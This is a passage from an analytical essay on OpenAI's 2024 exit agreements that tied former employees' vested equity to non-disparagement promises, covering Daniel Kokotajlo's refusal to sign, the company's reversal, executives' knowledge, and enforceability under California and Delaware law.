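OpenAI disclosed the condition on vested units when people joined, in the grant agreement they received with their units. *OpenAI Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces one such agreement's release clause, which is almost identical to clause 7.5(c). To find out more, a new employee had to follow a reference to a second contract, the partnership agreement that preceded the Aestas agreement. The 2023 agreement also left out the text of the release, so even a careful reader would not have found the non-disparagement clause.

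All of that is in the documents. That people overlooked the condition because of the chain of references is an inference, though Piper's reporting supports it. She wrote that OpenAI did not tell people about the terms when it made job offers, and that nobody she had spoken to at the company had given the line much thought. A simpler explanation is that people starting a job rarely study what happens when they leave it.

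Those who did notice the line had little reason to worry about it, because "general release" has a familiar meaning. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a lifetime promise not to criticise is not a standard part of a general release. The lawyer had not seen the contracts and was not licensed in California, but the point concerns the ordinary use of the term. Piper thought that even someone who read the contract closely might have expected only a waiver of claims. This is a judgement, since nobody appears to have surveyed the staff.

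The word "vested" probably reassured staff further. According to Vox, technology workers tend to assume that vested equity is theirs for good, like salary already in the bank. This is a reporter's generalisation, but it fits the usual practice at start-ups, and OpenAI used the word throughout its papers. Staff also had no example to correct the assumption. If everyone signs, nobody loses any units, and people can easily forget a condition they have never seen enforced.

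Paragraph 10 forbade former staff from warning their colleagues. Paragraph 14 also barred them from interfering with OpenAI's relationship with "current or prospective employees", which a cautious person might have read as a ban on advising a friend against taking a job there. The labour-law exception may have allowed some of these conversations, but a leaver who relied on that reading would have risked half a million dollars. The clauses are in the form, but it is harder to document how much they kept staff from learning the terms, because there is no record of warnings that nobody gave. Piper reported that vague rumours went around the company while many employees still did not know the details, which is roughly what one would expect if leavers mostly kept quiet.

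Outsiders also saw signs of this silence. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very capable future AI systems, announced in early 2024 that he had resigned. According to Mowshowitz, he answered "no comment" when people asked why. Before Vox confirmed that a secret agreement bound former staff, participants in the online discussion *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA* suspected that one existed, but the people who knew could not tell them.

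Employees who reached the last step had a week to understand a form they had never seen. A lawyer would have had to compare it with the grant agreements and two company agreements. In paragraph 9, employees also confirmed that they were signing voluntarily and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. The seven-day limit and the refused extensions are documented. That they kept people from getting advice is an inference, though a strong one for the two employees who asked for more time to have the papers reviewed. The man who did get a lawyer received different terms, which suggests advice could change the outcome, though one case can't show how often.

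None of this proves that anyone at OpenAI designed the sequence to trap people, and leavers faced the same choice whether or not anyone did. A company could end up with the same result by combining a partnership template, an aggressive separation template and a human resources team that followed instructions. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation because the people he asked told him that such terms are rare and that lawyers do not usually add them unprompted.

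### The case for the company

Employers commonly use releases, and staff had agreed to sign one. Non-disparagement clauses are common too. Mowshowitz quotes one person who said that every company they had worked for had put one in the offer letter. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, called the treatment of OpenAI's staff outrageous but thought it fairly standard for a non-disparagement agreement to forbid mention of itself. OpenAI also had better reasons than most companies to want discretion, because a leak about how it builds its models could help competitors or hostile governments. The form also expressly allowed staff to go to government agencies, where reports of illegal conduct belong.

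The argument about leaks justifies the confidentiality clause but does little to justify the non-disparagement clause, which covered opinions based entirely on public information. The comparison with other employers also leaves out what they offer and when. Someone who finds a non-disparagement clause in an offer letter can negotiate or take another job, but OpenAI's staff first saw the clause only after they had earned the units it put at risk.

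Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law about whether the papers were standard. It quoted only one opinion, from the employment lawyer Benton-Hayes, who objected to the threat against vested equity, not to releases or severance deals in general. Piper looked for other large companies that did the same and found only TikTok and a somewhat similar older dispute at Skype. She also wrote that the other leading AI labs had no such policy. Her search would have missed agreements that are still secret, so the practice may be more common than she could tell.

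OpenAI's remaining defence is that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. No public case contradicts this, and OpenAI released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms within a week of Vox's first report. But OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat against people who signed. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of no one who had refused to sign before Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024. If that is right, OpenAI's practice of leaving vested equity alone had hardly been tested.

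## Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and OpenAI's change of policy

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to Time, and resigned in April 2024. He explained on his page at LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, that he had lost confidence in how the company would behave around the time of AGI, as Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than people. Someone who had signed the General Release would have risked their units by posting that explanation, because it was public, critical and likely to hurt OpenAI's reputation.

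### What he expected to lose

Kokotajlo described the decision in a LessWrong discussion that spring. A user called simeon_c had suggested that AI safety funders repay part of his loss, to reward him and to encourage future departing staff to refuse as well. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another reader that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up.

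Time put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family's other assets came to roughly

$2,000,000 × 15/85 ≈ $353,000.

Both figures are estimates, and he could not check them against an open market. By these estimates, he was risking more than five times what his family would have had left. He told readers not to worry and said his family was doing fine.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, and was willing to give up the money, because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company. He did not yet know what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little. OpenAI's form gave leavers a week to decide whether to give up the right to criticise the company for good.

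Refusing did not leave him free to say everything. He had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined, and they still applied.

Some readers of the discussion could not believe the terms. One argued that Kokotajlo must mean unvested equity, but later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

Others debated whether he was right to refuse. Someone who wanted to do good with $2 million could have signed, kept the units and eventually given the money away. One commenter thought Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more, because a person under a broad secrecy or non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should not lead AI safety organisations or work on policy. Another, who had signed at least three confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, thought this went too far. He argued that ordinary confidentiality agreements cover only what the signer learns under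 them, and that the real problem is secret non-disparagement agreements, because others may read the signer's silence as approval. The second position is more convincing, because Kokotajlo was still under a confidentiality agreement and it did not stop him from becoming a critic.

Another commenter thought donors should fund a lawsuit instead of compensating people individually. A court ruling could protect departing staff who had never heard of a compensation fund, and it would not let OpenAI benefit from its threat.

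### Whether he lost the units

Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion that he "gave up" equity, and Piper reported in May that he had had to surrender it. But the 2023 agreement gave employees 60 days after leaving to sign. If his last day was in April, as the reports suggest, his deadline was between May 31 and June 29. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, so it dropped the threat before the clause would have taken effect against him.

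Given that timing, he kept the units unless he gave them up some other way. Time later wrote that refusing "would have" cost him the equity, which is consistent with this. The dates also weaken OpenAI's defence that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, because the one person publicly known to have refused still had at least a week to sign.

### From the first report to the memo

In mid-May two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned within days of each other. One of them, Jan Leike, at first posted only "I resigned." People outside the company began asking why its former staff said so little. Piper explained why in her first report, on Friday, May 17. She had seen the exit agreement, and Kokotajlo had confirmed publicly that refusing to sign it meant giving up a large sum. People who had signed it could not safely have confirmed this.

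OpenAI's position changed several times over the next six days. After the report appeared, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The reply helped people who had refused to sign or were about to leave, but not the larger group who had already signed. They had promised lifelong silence to keep units that OpenAI now said they would have kept anyway, and the promise still bound them.

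Altman went further on Saturday, May 18, writing on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it and apologised, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He wrote that the team had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee who was worried about an old agreement they had signed could contact him to have it fixed.

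To use that offer, a former employee had to ask the chief executive personally for permission to criticise his company. The offer also covered only people who had signed, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out to Kokotajlo.

On Wednesday, May 22, Vox published the company documents. The same day Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By that evening OpenAI had given Vox a broader statement, which began "As we shared with employees today" and said the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers. It would also release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the clause was mutual. OpenAI sent the memo to former employees on Thursday, so current staff apparently heard about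 the release before most of the former employees it covered.

### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

The memo's promises fell short of ending the exit terms, though much of the press coverage treated it as their end. The table shows OpenAI's position on May 23, 2024, as CNBC, Bloomberg and Vox reported it.

| Term | Position on May 23, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of vested units | OpenAI promised not to do it, whether or not the person had signed |
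| Promise not to criticise OpenAI | Lifted, unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return |
| Promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff | OpenAI would not enforce it |
| Confidentiality of OpenAI's technical and business information | Still in force |
| Legal claims given up in the release | No change reported |
| Exclusion from tender offers | No promise |
| Forced redemption at fair market value | No promise |

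The first promise in the memo was broader than Altman's. His post ruled out cancellation only for people who declined to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement, so someone who had signed and then criticised the company could still have worried about paragraph 11 of the release. OpenAI wrote in the memo, with no conditions, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units".

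OpenAI's standard form was one-sided, so anyone with a mutual clause had probably negotiated it, and senior people with lawyers were the most likely to have done so. The exception for mutual clauses may therefore have kept some of the best-informed former staff silent. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, without giving a number. Several former employees confirmed publicly that they had received the message. Anyone OpenAI had left out could not safely have complained.

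OpenAI also left the waiver of legal claims in place, as far as the reports show. An employee who had signed away a retaliation claim in 2023 could now publicly accuse the company of retaliation but still could not sue over it.

Piper's main objection was that OpenAI had not promised that it would not exclude anyone from selling shares for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. OpenAI changed its sale rules the following month, but its reply to the senators that summer contained no such promise.

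### What the executives knew

In Altman's apology, "this" may refer to OpenAI's staff threatening people with the loss of their units to get the exit papers signed, or to OpenAI having the power to cancel vested units at all.

Sam Altman signed the 2023 agreement, which contained the power to claw back equity. Piper found that all three signatures on the signature page were his. In his post, he described the provision as part of "our previous exit docs", but it was also in the agreement that governed the equity of everyone then working at OpenAI. Staff who read only his post would not have learned that.

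Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, because chief executives sign long contracts that lawyers prepare. Kwon's statement that the provision dated from 2019 also helps Altman a little, because the lawyers could have carried it over from the earlier partnership agreement without raising it again. Vox asked OpenAI how such clauses could have entered the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied with an apology for the distress to staff but did not answer the question directly.

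If Altman was referring only to the threats, the documents are stronger evidence against other executives than against him. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the head of OpenAI's people team, signed the termination letter, and Lightcap signed the General Release. If these three read what they signed, they knew that OpenAI was using vested equity to obtain releases.

The claim that OpenAI was already fixing the problem is also weaker than it sounds. Altman and Kwon both dated the discovery to about a month earlier, in mid or late April. Yet Lightcap signed exit papers on the old terms as late as April 29. He may not have heard about the problem, or the company may have kept using the old form while lawyers drafted a new one. Either way, people who left that month still faced a threat that some people at the company had recognised as a mistake.

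Neither man explained how the team came to notice the clause. Kokotajlo left without signing in the same month, April. His refusal may have drawn attention to the clause, because someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to enforce it, but this is only a guess from the dates.

Critics of Altman's account also argue that people rarely give up the right to criticise for nothing, so if he knew that nearly everyone who left was signing, he had good reason to ask why. The argument holds only if he knew what the exit papers contained and how many people signed them. Lightcap, whose name was on the release, is harder to excuse on this point.

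Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, made the most direct accusation in a court declaration attached to the brief that twelve former employees offered in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit agreements (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). According to Futurism, Altman denied at an all-hands meeting that he had known of the clause, and Vox then published the documents with his signature. This sequence fits the events of May 22, although Futurism did not say which meeting Markov meant.

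Markov's declaration is useful evidence that Altman repeated to his own staff the denial he had posted on X. It is weaker evidence of what Altman knew, because Markov infers that Altman lied largely from the signature, which Vox had already reported. Markov had interests on both sides. He worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

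OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. Its statement to Goldman was about the planned restructuring and the nonprofit's future. The judge later refused to accept the former employees' brief, partly because it contained factual assertions that did not help with the legal questions then before her. She therefore did not test Markov's account.

The lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026, and Altman's honesty was one of its main subjects. In recorded testimony, a former board member told the jury that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On May 12, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

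Molo then listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived people. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. The newspaper's detailed account of the day includes no question about the exit agreements. The jury sided with Altman, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but it was deciding Musk's claims about the charity, so the verdict does not settle what Altman knew about the clause.

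Altman has conceded that he should have known, and his signature alone makes that hard to dispute. It is plausible but unproven that he did know and lied about it. An email or witness showing that he was shown the clause before April 2024 would do much to settle the question.

### Why the reversal came so quickly

OpenAI at first declined to call its position a change, but less than a week later it had released most of its former staff. Its current employees probably had a lot to do with this. They held the same units under the same agreement and would face the same exit papers if they left, so the threat to their former colleagues applied to them too.

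Employees' anger was reported only through unnamed sources. Vox described a "firestorm" inside the company. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some employees objected to making shares conditional on silence, even though non-disclosure agreements are common in the industry. The three executives who answered questions on May 22 had all signed relevant documents.

Current staff could also harm OpenAI more than former staff could. Six months earlier, after the board dismissed Altman, he had arranged to move to Microsoft, and most employees were prepared to follow him. He was soon reinstated. OpenAI's managers knew from that episode how quickly the staff could leave together.

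The clause also became more expensive for OpenAI once people knew about it. Suppose a candidate is offered $1 million in units and sees a 10% chance of losing them in a dispute when leaving. The units are then worth about $900,000 to the candidate, or less if the candidate dislikes risk. To make up the difference, OpenAI would have to offer at least $1.11 million in units, since a 90% chance of keeping that amount is worth about $1 million. While the terms were secret, OpenAI could use the threat without offering the extra equity.

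Other factors probably contributed. OpenAI was also in a public dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson over a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers, and it had reason to want one fewer controversy. Its lawyers may have doubted that a court would uphold the cancellation. OpenAI says a correction was already under way. That could explain the new paperwork, which affects only people who have yet to leave, but not why OpenAI released people who had already signed. As late as May 18, Altman was offering to fix old agreements only for those who contacted him.

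The general release came four days later, on the day of the staff meeting and Vox's second report, so the effect of the staff's anger cannot be cleanly separated from that of the publicity. But when one departing employee hired a lawyer and objected in private earlier that spring, OpenAI only changed its threat. The company already had his legal arguments then, and by late May its current staff had also read the terms.

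## Whether courts would enforce the cancellation of vested equity

No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether OpenAI could cancel vested units. The company withdrew the threat before Kokotajlo's 60 days had run out, and nobody else is known to have tested it. Whether courts would have enforced the cancellation has to be inferred from statutes and from decisions about other companies' stock. These suggest different answers in California, where most of the staff worked, and in Delaware, where OpenAI had set up the company that issued the units.

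Whether a court would enforce cancellation also depends on what the employee refused to sign. The 2023 agreement required a release of claims, and the form OpenAI sent out added lifelong promises of silence. A judge could uphold cancellation for refusing the release but not for refusing to keep quiet.

### Whether OpenAI gave anything in return

All OpenAI offered staff in return for the release was letting them keep their vested units, and doing what one already owes does not normally count as consideration. If staff already owned the units, they got nothing for promising not to criticise the company, and a court should not enforce the promise.

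OpenAI could reply that the units lapsed without a release under clause 7.5(c), so a leaver who signed did get something.

A recent Delaware case, Chertok v. OnSolve, helps answer this question. In the case, which *Conditioning Merger Payment on Release Constituted Breach of Certificate* (2026) covered in April 2026, a company had bought another for $250 million and refused to pay one stockholder for his shares until he signed a document containing a broad release of claims. According to Sidley's *Delaware Court of Chancery Draws a Line on Release Conditions in M&A* (2026), the judge found a breach of the acquired company's charter, relying on earlier Delaware authority that a buyer cannot make a stockholder give a release to receive merger money unless the release has its own consideration.

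OpenAI's staff were in a weaker position than that stockholder in one respect, because they accepted the release condition when they accepted the units, whereas he had never agreed to the merger terms. Delaware judges enforce release conditions that were in the contract from the start, and the Court of Chancery did so for that reason in a 2024 dispute over severance pay.

But OpenAI's exit form asked for much more than the release that staff had accepted with their units. The OnSolve reasoning fits those additions well, since OpenAI was asking for something new before letting people keep what it already owed them. This is probably the best argument against the exit papers, and it works under Delaware law as well as California law.

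Courts generally don't ask whether the two sides of a bargain are equal in value, so a modest payment or a matching promise from OpenAI not to disparage the employee might have been enough to bind someone who was leaving. The people with mutual clauses, whom OpenAI did not release in May 2024, were therefore probably bound more firmly than those it did release.

### Whether vested units are wages in California

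Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*) bars an employer from requiring an employee to release a claim to wages that are due unless the employer has paid those wages. A release that breaches the section is void, and the employer commits a misdemeanor. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that holding back a bonus or deferred pay to gain leverage over a departing employee "can backfire" for this reason. If vested units are wages, OpenAI's exit papers look like an example of this practice.

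The best authority for treating vested equity as wages is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his pay as discounted company stock that would vest after two years. He resigned in March 1996, before any of it had vested, and forfeited 82 shares along with the pay he had used to buy them. The court held that restricted stock is a wage, but Schachter still lost because he had not stayed the two years required to earn full ownership.

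An OpenAI employee could cite that decision to argue that someone who has stayed for the whole vesting period has earned the stock, so the employer must hand it over. OpenAI could cite the court's statement that an employee earns incentive pay only on meeting its conditions, and argue that the release is one more condition. The employee's argument seems stronger. The court was discussing conditions that encourage people to stay and work well, which a release of legal claims signed after the work is finished does not do. The court also accepted that employers and employees cannot contract around the wage-payment rules, even voluntarily.

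Courts have given stock options less protection. In *International Business Machines Corp. v. Bajorek* (1999), IBM's option agreements required a former employee to return his profits if he joined a competitor within six months of exercising the options. The Ninth Circuit held that the options were not wages because, as Adishian Law's *Wages Revisited* explains, options are not "amounts" of money and nobody can fix or ascertain their value in the way the wage statute requires. California courts did not have to follow this federal reading of state law, but a California appeal court took the same view in *Shah v. Skillz* in April 2024, a few weeks before the OpenAI story broke.

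OpenAI's units fall between Schachter's stock and Bajorek's options. Employees paid nothing to exercise them and held a present right to any distributions, much as Schachter had a present right to dividends. But unlike Citigroup's stock, which had a daily market price, the units had a price only when OpenAI arranged a sale. The $0 value on staff's tax forms would have helped OpenAI argue that nobody could determine the units' worth, though the company itself put a dollar value on them when it made job offers. No California decision on such profit units appears to settle the question.

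Even if a court treated vested equity as wages, a former employee might still lose. *Employee's Release of Wage Claims Enforceable* (Glazer, 2009) describes a ruling that section 206.5 allows a release when the parties genuinely dispute what the employer owes, and the California Court of Appeal's *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix, Inc* (2009) concerned similar releases from restaurant workers. That exception fits a dispute over unpaid overtime better than it fits OpenAI's case, because the company did not dispute how many units anyone had vested. OpenAI could also argue that Aestas, not the employer, issued the units, or that the section voids only the release of wage claims, not the other promises.

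Employees can also win a contract claim even if their wage claim fails. Gautam Shah had accepted options at Skillz, a mobile gaming company, in return for less cash. According to CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not “Wages” in California* (2024), his vested options expired immediately if the company dismissed him for cause, but otherwise he had three months to exercise them. Skillz claimed cause because he had forwarded a confidential report to his personal email. The jury disagreed and awarded about $11.6 million, according to National Law Review's *Stock Options Are Not Wages Under The Labor Code* (2024), though the trial judge attached a condition to the award, so the final sum may have been lower. An OpenAI employee whom the company removed from Aestas on a pretext could have brought a similar claim.

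### Limits on restraints of trade and on silence

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids, with limited exceptions, any contract that restrains someone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business" (quoted in KMM 2000). California judges have applied it to financial penalties for competing as well as to outright bans. In Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley (1965), the state's supreme court refused to let an employer end a pension because the retired employee had gone to work for a competitor. The Bajorek court took a narrower view of the statute and let IBM recover option profits, reasoning that the employee had not been completely shut out of his field.

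The section would matter if OpenAI had cancelled a leaver's units for joining a rival lab, perhaps by calling the person's membership "materially adverse" to the company. It helps less against the exit papers as written, because a non-disparagement clause does not restrain most people's trade. A former researcher who cannot criticise OpenAI can still work for Anthropic or Google. Someone whose next job is to assess AI companies in public, at a think tank or a newspaper, would have a better argument that the clause restrains their trade.

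Since 2022, California Government Code section 12964.5 has barred employers from putting a term in a separation agreement that stops the employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including anything the employee reasonably believes is illegal. A non-disparagement clause that limits what an employee can say about workplace conditions is unenforceable unless the employer adds a sentence explaining that the employee remains free to discuss unlawful conduct. The protection covers talking to journalists, so the exemptions in OpenAI's form for labour-law rights and reports to agencies would not by themselves have satisfied it.

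The same section requires employers to tell employees that they have the right to consult a lawyer and to give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day limit may have come from this rule, because seven calendar days normally contain five business days. If so, OpenAI gave its staff roughly the legal minimum time to review a document that put several years' pay at risk.

Section 12964.5 gives the critics in this dispute little protection. An employer may still ask for a general release, and the section covers only unlawful conduct, so it excludes most complaints about weak safety testing.

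In McLaren Macomb (2023), the US National Labor Relations Board ruled on a Michigan hospital's offer of severance pay to 11 furloughed workers if they kept the terms confidential and did not disparage the hospital. The Board held that merely offering such broad terms was unlawful, because employees have a right to discuss working conditions with one another and with the public. OpenAI's ban on disclosing the terms of its release, which kept leavers from warning colleagues, looks much like the hospital's confidentiality requirement.

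The decision has several limits. The law does not cover supervisors, a category that includes many senior people at a lab. It protects statements connected to working conditions, so an engineer's complaint about pressure to skip safety reviews is more likely to be protected than one about the dangers of AI in general. Workers have six months to file a charge. A federal appeals court later enforced the Board's order against the hospital without adopting its broader rule, so employers can still argue that the rule is wrong.

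### Why Delaware law favours the company

Delaware courts generally enforce contracts as written, including harsh ones. The main authority is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). Six partners left the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. Their partnership agreement spread part of what the firm owed them over four years and let the firm stop paying anyone who competed. Each partner lost between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million.

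The trial judge had ruled for the partners. She thought that a clause like this could discourage people from changing jobs as effectively as a ban, so a court should ask whether it was reasonable, and she found that four years was unreasonable. The Supreme Court reversed her, reasoning that a ban on competing can deprive someone of a livelihood, while a forfeiture leaves the person free to take the job and give up the money. It concluded that judges should enforce the bargain unless they find unconscionability, bad faith or other extraordinary circumstances.

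Two parts of that reasoning help OpenAI. The court relied on a Delaware statute that lets partnership agreements impose penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary contract could not. It noted that a matching statute covers limited liability companies, and Aestas was one. The court also enforced the terms even though the trial judge had found that the partners had to accept them without negotiation.

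The Delaware Supreme Court's *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024) left OpenAI's staff little reason to think that vested units were safer than the unpaid money Cantor Fitzgerald had withheld. Rutledge, a plant manager on a salary of $109,000, left a car-parts company and soon joined a competitor. The company sued to recover the proceeds of stock that had vested, and that he had sold, over eight years. The court advised that its reasoning in the Cantor Fitzgerald case applied to stock awards outside partnerships, even where the employee had to return money already received. The court added that companies might offer fewer such benefits if judges did not enforce the conditions. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, the case then went back to the trial court to determine whether Rutledge had broken the agreement, not whether the agreement was reasonable.

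Both cases concerned people who went to work for competitors. The decision closest to OpenAI's clause is an earlier one, from a part of the Cantor Fitzgerald litigation that nobody appealed. The partnership agreement let the firm make payment depend on a release "in a form and substance satisfactory" to its managing partner, which is almost the wording of clause 7.5(c). Brad Ainslie, who was in a lawsuit with one of the firm's affiliates, declined to sign. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Ainslie, Brad, et al. v. Cantor Fitzgerald LP* that he was not entitled to $350,749 from his own capital account. The judge, who had struck down the competition terms as unreasonable, enforced the release condition in a few paragraphs.

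Still, the ruling has limited weight. Ainslie gave the judge no legal authority and argued mainly that the firm should not have demanded a release while they were in litigation. The release covered only claims, and the contract allowed him to keep his claim to the payment itself. Nobody had asked him to stay silent for life. The partnership agreement separately penalised disparaging comments to the media, but the Delaware Supreme Court decided the appeal on competition alone. It did not rule on whether a Delaware company may take away a former partner's money for criticising it.

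Even in Delaware, an OpenAI employee would have had some arguments against cancellation. The reasoning in Cantor Fitzgerald depends on a person making an informed choice between the money and the competing job. OpenAI's staff accepted their units without seeing the release, so they could not have weighed a ban on criticism when they joined.

Delaware law also implies a duty of good faith in every company agreement, and the parties cannot remove it. A company that can decide which release is "acceptable" arguably breaks that duty if it uses this power to extract promises unrelated to legal claims. Littler, another firm that advises employers, lists fraud, duress, unconscionability and lack of consideration among the defences that survive the Cantor Fitzgerald decision. In Rutledge's case the Delaware Supreme Court left open whether a judge should examine a clawback so long and so costly that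 an unsophisticated person has no real choice. OpenAI would have replied that its researchers were well-paid professionals who could afford lawyers.

Someone who merely signed late has a narrower argument. In Thompson Street v. Sonova (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court said a judge may excuse a missed condition if it was not material to the agreement and the loss would be disproportionate. A leaver who returned the release on day 65 could argue that the five-day delay made no difference to OpenAI but cost them $525,000. However, Sonova concerned the sale of a company, and the Cantor Fitzgerald ruling treats forfeitures in partnership agreements more favourably, so it is unclear whether the argument would succeed against a company like Aestas.

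Together, the decisions suggest that OpenAI had a reasonable chance in Delaware of cancelling the units of someone who refused to sign a plain release of claims, but a poor chance if that person offered to sign the release and refused only the other terms.

### Which state's law, and who would decide

A California employee would want a California judge to apply California law, and Labor Code section 925 helps with that. It bars employers from requiring people who live and work in California, as a condition of employment, to take a local dispute elsewhere or give up the protection of California law. The employee can have such a term set aside unless a lawyer represented them in negotiating it. OpenAI might have answered that nobody had to accept units to work there, or that a company agreement is not an employment contract.

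A court could also apply different states' laws to different documents. In Rutledge's case, the federal judges applied Illinois law to his non-compete agreements and found them unenforceable, but applied Delaware law to his stock agreements, under which he could lose the proceeds. An OpenAI employee could have faced the same split, with California law voiding the promise not to criticise and Delaware law governing the cancellation.

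The dispute might never have reached a judge, because the release required private arbitration. That clause did not bind anyone who refused to sign, though other documents from their employment could have contained a similar one. Arbitrators also apply the law, but courts rarely overturn their awards for legal errors. The release also required the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, a rule that was vulnerable in California. The state's supreme court held in Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services (2000) that an employer who requires employees to arbitrate claims about certain basic employment rights cannot make them pay costs they would not face in court.

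A leaver therefore had arguments against almost every part of the papers but could not be sure which would be heard, or by whom.

### The Skype options of 2011

Skype's staff learned late what "vested" meant in their contracts, years before OpenAI's did. Yee Lee had left Skype, the internet calling company, after a little over a year with vested options and expected to share in the gain from its sale. Microsoft agreed in May 2011 to buy Skype for $8.5 billion from owners led by the private equity firm Silver Lake. The next month, Lee wrote a blog post titled *Upgrading Skype and Silver Lake to Evil*.

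He then learned that Skype could buy back his shares at the price he would pay for them. If an employee exercises options to buy 1,000 shares at $10 when the shares are worth $40, the gain should be $30,000. If the company then buys the shares back at $10 each, the gain is zero. His option agreement did not set out this power in full but referred to a separate partnership agreement for managers that did.

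Skype's defenders pointed out that Lee had signed the papers and that private equity owners often reserve buyback rights to reward staff who stay until a sale. Critics answered that start-up employees understand vested options to be theirs, and that a term that cancels their whole value does not belong in a second document. Both arguments came up again in 2024.

The Skype dispute produced no known court ruling, so it can't be cited as legal precedent. Skype also had a better legal position than OpenAI, because it relied on a repurchase right whose terms existed in writing when Lee joined, and it did not use that right to stop him talking. His post made the clause widely known. Someone leaving OpenAI in 2023 could not have published an equivalent post without risking their units.

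### Laws that protect people who report to the authorities

Whistleblower laws protect some of what former staff might say, mostly when they say it to the government. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, bars anyone from impeding a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up any reward for reporting to the agency. These rewards are between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects in a successful case above $1 million.

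In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

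The form that Vox published supports part of the complaint. It made departing staff give up any money that resulted from reporting to government agencies, which is what Monolith was fined for. But it let them report without asking OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that they needed its consent, though staff may have signed other versions. No public penalty against OpenAI is known to have followed.

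California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American state law with whistleblower protections for employees of frontier AI developers. A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, and may not retaliate against an employee who does. The employee can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees, and covered employees who speak to the press, have to rely on other laws.

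The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues of both parties in May 2025, would go further. It would protect reports about security vulnerabilities and dangers in AI systems even where the conduct was not clearly illegal, and employers could not use a contract or an arbitration clause to remove that protection. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and nothing indicates that either chamber had passed it by late 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

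Each of these measures would help an employee whose company cancelled their units because of a protected report, since the cancellation would itself be an unlawful threat or act of retaliation. But the measures don't protect vested equity in general, and they would have done little for Kokotajlo, whose dispute was over a promise not to criticise the company in public.

### How a threat works without a court behind it

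Suppose the employee with $525,000 in vested units thinks a court would probably reject the cancellation. Refusing to sign still means a lawsuit or an arbitration. If that costs $150,000 that the employee cannot recover, the expected result of refusing is the chance of winning multiplied by $525,000, less $150,000. (The legal cost is an assumption, and a contested case could cost a good deal more.)

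| Chance of winning | Expected result of refusing | Shortfall compared with signing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $112,500 | $412,500 |
| 80% | $270,000 | $255,000 |
| 95% | $348,750 | $176,250 |
| 100% | $375,000 | $150,000 |

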